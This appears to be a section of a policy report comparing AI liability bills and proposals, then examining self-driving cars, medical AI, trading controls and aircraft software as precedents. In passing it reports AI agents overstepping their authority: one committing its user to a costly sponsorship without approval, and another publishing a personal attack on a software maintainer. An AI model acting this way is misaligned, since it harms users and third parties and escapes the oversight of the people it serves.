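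Two bills would narrow AI developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would protect developers of the largest models. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Assignments Committee that day (Illinois General Assembly, *AI MODEL SAFETY*, 2026). The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect developers of AI that professionals use to serve clients.

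| Proposal and latest step | Who pays | On what standard | For which harms | What part verification plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Developer | Liability for a model's unintended actions | Harm to third parties | A duty: models must meet federal safety standards |
| AI LEAD Act (introduced, September 2025) | Developer; sometimes deployer | Negligence, broken warranties, and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | Injury, property damage, and financial or psychological harm | Evidence only |
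| Vermont H.792 (introduced, 2026) | Developer; sometimes deployer | Negligence | Similar to the AI LEAD Act | A presumption of no defect for documented testing and auditing |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Developers only | Strict liability | Catastrophic harm | None |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | Developers, distributors and deployers | State product liability law | Harm that state law covers | Evidence only |
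| Illinois SB 3444 (sent to committee, February 2026) | Developer, if intentional, reckless or without the documents | Immunity from other claims | Harm to 100 people or $1 billion of property | A safe harbour for published documents |
| RISE Act (introduced, June 2025) | Professional; developer if reckless or without the documents | Professional negligence | Harm to the professional's clients | A safe harbour for published documents |
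| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn, 2025) | Whoever was at fault | Negligence, with help in proving causation | Harm that national law covers | Breach of a safety duty counts as fault |

### Unintended acts against third parties

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability would depend on what the model did and whether anyone intended it, so the victim might not have to identify a precaution that the developer neglected.

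Who could sue the developer depends on whether the user's intention or the developer's counts. If the user's counts, the stranger whose hotel room the travel company's agent cancelled would have a claim, and so would the gym member in Australia who allegedly lost a class place to someone else's agent. A company whose own agent paid a forged invoice would not, because it deployed the agent and so is not a third party. Someone whose computer an agent hacked on its user's orders would have no claim either, because the user intended the hack. If the developer's intention counts, the hacking victim could sue too, since no reputable developer wants its model to hack people for customers. Developers would then be liable for much of what their customers do.

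The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, could require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". So where the government thought human approval mattered most, a developer might not be allowed to replace it with formal verification or a promise to pay for harm.

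Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The bill includes civil penalties and leaves states free to adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, that draft could prevent states from passing bills like Vermont's.

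IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an earlier bipartisan discussion draft would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. Under that draft, a 30-day violation could have cost a company up to $30 million, but anyone harmed by it would still have needed a separate claim to recover any money.

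Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models, partly to give them more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, also wants product liability to discipline AI companies, but in place of government approval of models. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want both liability and government testing.

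### Strict liability for catastrophes

The ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, much as Weil wants courts to do for frontier AI in general. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over 12 months, so a developer could reach the threshold through separate accidents, without a single large disaster. If a model answered a billion medical questions in a year and one answer in 10 million led to a death, the developer would be strictly liable for all 100 deaths. If there were 99, the families would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

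Most harm caused by agents would fall below these thresholds. The bill wouldn't help the stranger whose room was cancelled, and it probably wouldn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face unless a court counted the platform as critical infrastructure.

The ARCH Act would make developers liable, but not deployers or users. It would cover only developers that trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold each state could adjust. If one company trains a model and another retrains it extensively, victims could recover their full damages from either, provided both meet the definition of a developer. The act would also void contracts that make a deployer reimburse the developer, because developers often use such terms to pass liability to customers with little ability to test the model.

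Verification gives a developer no legal protection under the ARCH Act. A proof would help only by preventing the harm or by showing that something else caused it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. But the bill does not require insurance, and the harms it covers are the ones most likely to exceed a company's assets.

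### Testing and control as evidence

The Institute's product liability bill covers smaller harms. It keeps the state's tests for a defective product but would have courts also consider the developer's testing, its security, and whether people could really control the model.

The control it calls for depends on the model's autonomy. A model that works interactively with a person should support approval of each action. One that works under supervision should let people monitor it and step in. For a model that acts alone within a limited domain, engineers should set its operating limits and safety constraints in advance, and people should still be able to monitor, change or stop it.

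This bill is the clearest of these proposals about what could replace approval of each action. A company could satisfy much of it with the $10,000 payment limit described earlier, and a proof that the limit holds would be good evidence that the constraint was real. The bill also discounts controls that people can't practically use. A developer couldn't rely on an approval button if its customers had to press it hundreds of times a day and had stopped reading the prompts.

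A developer that tested its model well could still be held liable. Complying with regulations or industry standards doesn't by itself defeat a claim, and courts can find a model defective even if its developer kept up with the state of the art. This is stricter than the European directive in cases where nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer must also keep its test results and logs for six years. If it can't produce them, the court may infer that they would have hurt its case.

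Vermont's H.792 requires more of the victim, who must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and, if she challenges the design, that a practical alternative would have reduced the risk. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a product's design, so the developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that it did not design them. It also covers financial harm, so the stranger could seek her $400. Deployers are not liable under the bill unless they substantially changed the product or deliberately misused it. If the travel company had merely licensed the booking agent, she would have to sue the developer under H.792 or the travel company under ordinary negligence law.

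One clause in the bill looks like a drafting mistake. It requires the plaintiff in a design case to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable unintended uses, but the drafters presumably meant that the developer failed to account for them. Read literally, the clause would require victims to prove that the developer took the care they accuse it of neglecting.

A provision of H.792 labelled a safe harbour requires the court to presume that a product is not defective if the developer has documented its testing, verification and auditing in line with industry best practice, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible, and disclosed the remaining risks. The developer must also publish a data sheet about the system, and has extra duties if children are likely to use it. Deployers get the same presumption if they have a reasonable risk management policy.

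The presumption changes less than its name suggests, because victims can rebut it and already have to prove that the design was defective. It may still influence a jury or help a developer end a weak case early.

### Publishing documents in return for immunity

SB 3444 offers much stronger protection for the worst harms. It covers "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill thus specifically covers final actions, but only when they cause harm on this scale.

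To qualify for the protection, a developer must publish a safety protocol before releasing the model, follow it, and publish a report summarising its test results. The developer is not protected if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but it is if it was only careless.

Suppose an agent acting alone disables a city's water treatment and 120 people die. The developer followed its published protocol, but a competent engineer would have spotted the flaw. If each family's loss is $10 million, the total is $1.2 billion. The ARCH Act would require the developer to pay all of it, however careful it had been. H.792 would require it to pay damages if the families could prove carelessness, and SB 3444 would require it to pay nothing.

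Under the Illinois threshold, if the same flaw killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody else, the developer would lose its protection and could owe $990 million. If the flaw killed one more person, the developer would owe nothing. This immunity removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, whereas a cap on damages would preserve some of it.

The protocol must describe how the developer tests for serious risks, what thresholds it uses and how it would respond, but the documents don't have to show that the model is safe. The protocol must also state "whether and how" outsiders assess the model, so a developer could comply by stating that none do. The developer may redact trade secrets. It can skip new documents if it foresees no material difference in risk between the new model and one it has already evaluated.

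A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or by complying with a substantially similar law in another state. Another option is to let a US federal agency study and evaluate its models, and the developer qualifies whatever the agency finds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer might therefore gain immunity in Illinois by producing documents and reports that California already requires.

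The exchange has some merit. A published protocol commits the developer to conduct that outsiders can check, and a developer that violates it loses the protection. But developers write their own protocols, so they can make them vague and therefore easier to comply with.

The RISE Act covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work. It has a better rationale because the professional remains responsible for checking the output. The developer must publish a model card, which summarises how the model works and how it performed in tests, and the specification that guides its behaviour. It must also tell professionals about known failures and keep these documents up to date. In return, clients can't sue the developer over the model's errors unless it was reckless or dishonest.

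That bargain makes sense when a doctor reads a suggested dose before prescribing it. If an agent sends the prescription itself, the doctor has no chance to act on the developer's warnings.

### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022, alongside what became the new product liability rules. The directive would have kept negligence as the standard but made it easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would presume that the breach had caused the output. The claimant would still have to show that the output caused the damage.

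For high-risk systems, the relevant duties came from the EU's AI Act. If a developer had failed to design its recruitment software so that people could oversee it, and the software had wrongly rejected a candidate, the candidate could have used that breach as proof of fault without having to trace the rejection to particular weights.

The proposal could also have helped victims whom the product directive leaves out, such as companies and people who suffer purely financial loss, if national law recognised their claims.

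In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it. Industry groups had argued that the new product liability rules and the AI Act already covered the problem. That same week, US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason for the withdrawal. The Commission's stated reason is little evidence of whether the directive's rules would have worked.

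The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new approach. Recent incidents have also raised the question of who should pay when an agent causes harm during testing, before anyone has sold it. The 2022 proposal was not written with such cases in mind.

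### Limited authority and confirmation

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require consumer agents to act only with user authorisation that is documented, limited in scope and revocable, and to keep records of what they do, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify technical standards for how agents prove their identity to online platforms.

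These duties suit formal methods better than most of what the other bills require. An ordinary program can enforce a rule such as "Spend no more than $200, only at this shop, until Friday", and engineers can verify that it does. But an agent could stay within every limit and still not serve the user. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that configures a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer.

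*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a standard that American courts could apply to AI agents acting without human approval, without a new statute. The paper examines a case from early 2026 in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

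Yao would have a court put four questions to the agent's log:

1. Did the user set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Was the act within the permissions the agent had?
4. Was the act high-risk, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

Heyneman set the goal, and the agent pursued it through sponsorship, a plausible means that he had never approved. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, who decides how to achieve the result the client has chosen. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Since a victim can't sue software, Yao would hold responsible the developer or deployer that let an agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

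If no chain of steps connects the goal to the act, the agent has substituted a goal of its own. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm. The comparison here is with an employee who abandons the job for private purposes. An employer normally isn't liable for what such an employee does. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

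Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard from these cases. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves a significant sum, or has legal consequences. The agent must also show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that reveal tampering. Yao would let courts hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging.

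Under this standard, the developer is liable because no human approved the agent's action. This is the opposite of a liability rule that lets an agent act without approval. Yao would still let a user knowingly waive confirmation for specific risks and then bear more of the blame, but a general waiver is not enough. In February 2026 a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and its operator hadn't read the post. Yao argues that permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover inventing damaging claims about someone.

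The standard is easier for a court to apply than examining a model's billions of weights, since a judge can see whether an agent had a confirmation step. Engineers could prove that no payment above $500 goes out without a recorded approval, but not that the agent recognises every action with legal consequences, because nobody has a formal rule for identifying them.

Its definition of high risk is also very broad, since almost every booking and email affects a third party. An agent that sends 200 emails a day might need 200 confirmations, and people would probably click through most of them, as Anthropic's testers did. The standard would work better if courts required confirmation only for unusual or costly actions and accepted narrow permissions for the rest, as Yao's discussion of scoped permissions allows.

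Another weakness of the comparison with contractors is that if users are liable only for methods they controlled, those who supervise less may owe less. Yao would address this by blaming users who knowingly grant blanket authority, but many people will never read the settings closely enough to know what they granted.

Even a careful user can check only what the interface shows. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned New York lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In such a case, the RISE Act would protect a developer that had published the required documents. Under Yao's proposal, liability would depend on what the lawyers saw on the screen. The developer might share liability if the interface presented the invented cases as retrieved ones, but the lawyers would remain liable if it gave clear warnings.

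### Would developer liability end open-weight release?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Developers lose control of such a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They can't monitor how people use it, install a runtime check on users' computers or withdraw it after discovering a flaw. Critics conclude that developers would stop publishing weights if they had to pay for whatever strangers later did with a model.

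In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open-weight models. They argued that such models widen access, strengthen competition and help with security, and asked for targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Slater (2026) objects in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many proposals assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards.

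Supporters of developer liability reply that only the developer can make the model safe. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill states that frontier developers have practically exclusive access to the training data, design choices and test results. A travel company that rents a model can limit what its agent does, but it can't retrain the model not to cancel strangers' hotel bookings.

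This reply is convincing for a model that its developer runs on its own servers. It is only partly true of an open-weight model, because a skilled customer can retrain a downloaded copy and anyone can put checks around it. But only the developer decides whether to publish the weights. It can test beforehand whether the safeguards are easy to remove, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The loss of control that critics describe is therefore also a reason to hold the developer responsible for harm it could have foreseen at release.

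The ARCH Act partly reflects this distinction. A developer that publishes weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, including altered versions, within five years of release. The general rule has no time limit and doesn't mention foreseeability. The bill doesn't specify whether the open-weight clause replaces the general rule. If courts decide that it does, these developers would get some relief.

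How much the clause would deter release depends on how dangerous the model is. Suppose misuse of an open-weight model could cause $10 billion of compensable damage. If the chance is one in 10,000 each year, the expected liability is $1 million a year, or $5 million over five years, which a company able to train a frontier model can afford. If the chance is one in 100, the expected liability over five years is $500 million, and the developer might well keep the weights private, as many people would want. But nobody can estimate such chances reliably, and a cautious board may refuse even a small risk of a $10 billion judgment.

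The problem of benefits that a developer can't capture is also worse here, because open-weight developers give the model away.

The Institute's product liability bill would be harder on developers of open-weight models in one respect. A developer normally escapes responsibility if someone else substantially alters the model, but not if the developer knew, or should have known, that releasing the model would make the change possible. It is well known that people retrain open-weight models to remove safeguards, so the original developer would usually still count as the manufacturer. The bill has no five-year limit, although the victim must prove that the model was defective.

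Size limits would protect most small projects from the ARCH Act, since few people can afford 10²⁶ operations. They would do little to help a victim collect damages from a foreign developer that publishes weights and has no assets in the United States. Because the ARCH Act exempts deployers, she would have to rely on ordinary law to sue the company that used the model.

The critics have shown that badly drafted liability rules could discourage open release, but not that every liability rule would end it. Slater himself describes recent California debates in which open-source developers persuaded legislators to amend bills without giving up their safety aims. A rule limited to severe harm foreseeable at release would meet much of the objection, while one imposing liability for every later use would not.

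### Do documents and audits amount to verification?

Several proposals use the word "verification" to mean tests and reviews. H.792 lists it between evaluation and validation. Two other federal bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, rely on what Hashim and colleagues call "independent verification organizations" to assess models. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These tests, reviews and audits can produce useful evidence, but not a formal proof.

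The documents in SB 3444 provide even less assurance, because they can show that a developer faithfully followed a poor procedure. H.792 requires testing, but only to the level of industry best practice, and the industry can't yet verify large models. If a developer documents 30,000 representative trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, agents that take 10 million actions a year would commit 1,000 harmful acts, and in each case the court would start by presuming that the product wasn't defective.

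The SAFE AI Act comes closer to a real check because government staff would do the testing, and a model could fail. Independence matters when a result protects a company from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) questions a frontier developer's policy framework over its plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch. It says the government could run the assessments faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. The institute also thinks the framework depends on liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, to give the other obligations consequences.

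A legislature could limit a safe harbour to the exact property that a developer had proved. If the developer had a computer-checked proof that a runtime check enforced a $10,000 daily spending cap, and logs showing that every payment had gone through that check, a court could presume that the agent was not defective with respect to overspending. The safe harbour would not protect the developer if the agent paid a forged invoice.

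None of the proposals would reduce a developer's liability in return for a formal proof about its agent's behavior. Such a rule would reward developers for proofs that engineers can already produce, without excusing failures that no proof covers. An independent party would have to approve the specification first, because a developer that wrote its own could set a limit too weak to matter, such as a billion dollars a day in spending, and claim protection for proving that its agent stays within it.

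## What was required where machines already act without approval

Cars, eye tests, trading programs and flight computers all take consequential actions without a person approving each one. If formal verification and a liability rule are the usual conditions for allowing this, most of these fields should have both.

### A following distance that engineers can prove safe

The most direct attempt to combine formal verification with liability rules comes from self-driving cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules written as mathematics. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and thought it "naive at best" to rely on ever more test miles. They wanted to prove that a self-driving car never causes a crash, rather than that it is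 never in one, because a car hemmed in on a busy motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it.

Proving that a self-driving car won't cause a crash requires a definition of causing one. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" takes its definition from the duty of care in negligence law, which it turns into five rules. The car must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or assume that others will yield when it has the right of way. It must be careful where it can't see far, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

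The first rule shows how the method works. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up for its whole response time and then brakes only gently. A gap is safe if the rear car still doesn't touch the front one. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during it, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the front car will brake.

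Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s².

1. During the response time the rear car covers 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s.
2. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 31²/8 = 120.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 30²/16 = 56.25 metres.
4. The gap must be at least 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 = 79.1 metres.

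The proof resembles the one for the spending cap. While the gap is safe, there can be no collision. As soon as it becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond as assumed in the formula, so it either restores the gap or stops before touching the car in front. Once stopped, it may not move off until the gap is safe again. Each safe stretch of driving is therefore followed by another, however long the journey.

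*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that the rules were written as equations of motion rather than in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. It supplied a logical version. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about moving systems, to prove that there would be no collisions, but only for motion along the lane.

The guarantee depends on the braking rates assumed. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 50 metres, and the rear car hits it at about 7 m/s (16 miles per hour). Under the model the rear car has done nothing wrong, which would surprise most people. Assuming the front car can brake at up to 10 m/s² raises the required gap to 90 metres. Assuming it can stop instantly raises the gap to 135 metres, and traffic would barely flow. But if the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², 39 metres is enough. Shalev-Shwartz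 and colleagues want regulators to set these values. Their choice would determine how much risk other people must accept and who is to blame when the gap is too short.

The proof also assumes the speeds and the gap are known, but a real car has to measure them, partly with learned models. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors statistically and calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of a billion, would be enough to validate the sensors if separate sensing systems fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby consider perception the main obstacle for guards of this kind, because a guard that keeps a car away from other vehicles usually needs AI to detect them.

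### How driverless cars get their permits

The main permit systems do not require an RSS proof. An IEEE standard from 2022 lists the assumptions that models like RSS should state, but does not set their values. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping does set minimum following distances, such as 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, and authorities check them with track tests, road tests and audits.

California permits self-driving cars in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer the cars to the public. It needs separate approval to charge passengers. At each stage the company describes where and in what conditions the cars will drive, certifies that it has tested them there, and shows that it could pay at least $5 million in damages. The state also relies heavily on what happens after it grants a permit. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco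 hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A proof about following distance would have been irrelevant to this accident. Within weeks the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

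Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that nobody has turned into a specification a computer could check. The Act is much more exact about responsibility. According to Interface, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for the way the car drives itself, and responsibility passes to the company behind the technology. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to show that the software was defective. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027, so the liability rule was settled years before the first ordinary permit.

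#### The crash record

Permission to expand has come to depend on results. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, counts 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
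|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The comparison is retrospective, and nobody assigned journeys at random to robots or people. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and the human figures from police records. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury benchmark because police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. It does not correct for unreported crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. The human benchmark leaves out freeways. Waymo stands to gain from a favorable result, but it publishes the list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculation. The peer-reviewed *Comparison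 of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied the same kind of comparison to the first 56.7 million miles.

An 82% difference is too large for these weaknesses to explain. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three over this distance.

The weakest result is for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, against an expected 169, a fall of 48%. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so many may involve people driving into a Waymo car, which no rule about Waymo's own following distance could prevent. Insurance claims are a better guide to fault, because a liability insurer pays mainly when its own customer was to blame. In a December 2024 study, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury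 claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have generated. The bodily injury figure is based on only two claims, so it is much less certain than it looks.

### An eye test that no doctor reads

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning in 12 months. No clinician interprets the pictures. A referral leads to a human examination, but a recommendation to return in 12 months is closer to a final action, since the patient may go a year without any specialist looking at her eyes.

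The FDA's main evidence was a trial that Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published in 2018. They enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. Among the 819 patients they could analyse, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The targets, set before the trial, were 85% and 82.5%.

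Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease. At those rates, the software sends 13 of them home and refers 84 healthy people unnecessarily. This falls far short of the standard that defenders of proof have in mind, but the FDA compared it with current practice, in which about half of people with diabetes didn't see an eye doctor every year. A missed case could also be caught at the next screening. Nobody proved anything about the neural networks, but the FDA kept the task small by allowing the software only with one model of camera and only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease.

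The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, agreed to accept liability for the software's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance, though the FDA had not required this. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous medical AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses. Doctors had good reason to want this, since they would otherwise be the most likely to be sued. A clinic that buys such a device has no one on staff who can check its diagnoses, so the company's acceptance of liability probably mattered more to it than another percentage point of accuracy.

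### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, a conversational AI interviews the patient and then makes a decision with direct effects, so it is closer to the agents discussed elsewhere in this report. The pilot launched in January 2026 under a state programme that waives rules for AI companies.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for one of 192 listed drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI can't change a dose or renew controlled substances. It confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label, checks a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent test results. Anything unusual goes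 to a doctor.

Human review then shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) instead reported a threshold of 250 renewals for each category of drug, which would mean far more review.

If none of the 250 patients in the first phase received a harmful renewal, that would show only that the rate of harm is below about 1.2%, by the rule of three. In the third phase, if the AI issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were harmful, the reviewers would see at most one of them on average. The design makes sense only if most mistakes are mild and someone else, such as the pharmacist or the patient, notices the rest. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued a renewal and can send it back to a doctor.

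The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They asked for more information on the rest, and after a second doctor's review, at least one of the two doctors had approved 97% of the recommendations. Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

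But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors might never learn of it. The state has begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

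Doctors objected anyway. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for a halt, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The American College of Physicians argued that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. A check that compares the prescription with a list would miss that, even if the check were formally verified. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

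Who pays is less clear than in the eye-screening case. The contract makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for operating and monitoring the system, protects the state from claims, and leaves injured patients their existing legal remedies without creating new ones. The state also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI issued. This keeps the doctor from taking the blame for the AI's mistakes, but only before the licensing authority. Doctronic says its malpractice policy covers the AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company is responsible for mistakes in the way a prescribing doctor would be. Utah let the pilot begin without a clear answer, and after the launch it reported changes to the pilot's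 terms and conditions "to clarify liability".

### Limits on trading programs

Trading programs have placed orders without human approval for decades, far faster than anyone could review them. Since the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010, American brokers have had to put automatic controls between such programs and the exchange. The controls must block any order that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and any that looks like a mistake because of its price or size. The broker must run the controls itself, review them every year, and have its chief executive certify them. European rules also require firms to test each algorithm before use and to have a "kill" function that cancels all its outstanding orders at once.

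These controls are runtime checks that engineers could verify much as they would a spending cap, but the SEC requires only that the controls be "reasonably designed".

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital had new software on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth began sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades and built up positions of more than $6 billion. It lost over $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million.

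Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions built up, but it had not connected the limit to any automatic control. A useful proof would have shown that every order had to pass a check against the limit. Proving only that the limit's arithmetic was correct would have been easy, but useless while orders could bypass the check.

Knight was clearly liable, because a trade binds the firm that makes it, whatever its program was meant to do. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks, so Knight bore nearly the whole loss and needed a rescue within days. It had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident but still overlooked one server, so a clear rule on who pays does not guarantee that a firm will be careful.

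### Proof in aircraft software

Aviation comes closest to requiring proof before a machine may act without approval. Flight-control computers adjust an aircraft's control surfaces many times a second, and no pilot approves each movement. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept, engineers rate software by the worst effect its failure could have. At the highest of five levels, they must trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. Their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself, and someone other than the author must check much of the work.

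A 2011 supplement, DO-333, allows but doesn't require engineers to use formal methods in place of some of this testing and review. Airbus had already begun to do so. In 2003 an analysis tool called Astrée proved that the A340's main flight-control program, with 132,000 lines of code, could never divide by zero, overflow a number or read outside its memory. Such a proof rules out these errors, but it doesn't show that the program flies the aircraft well.

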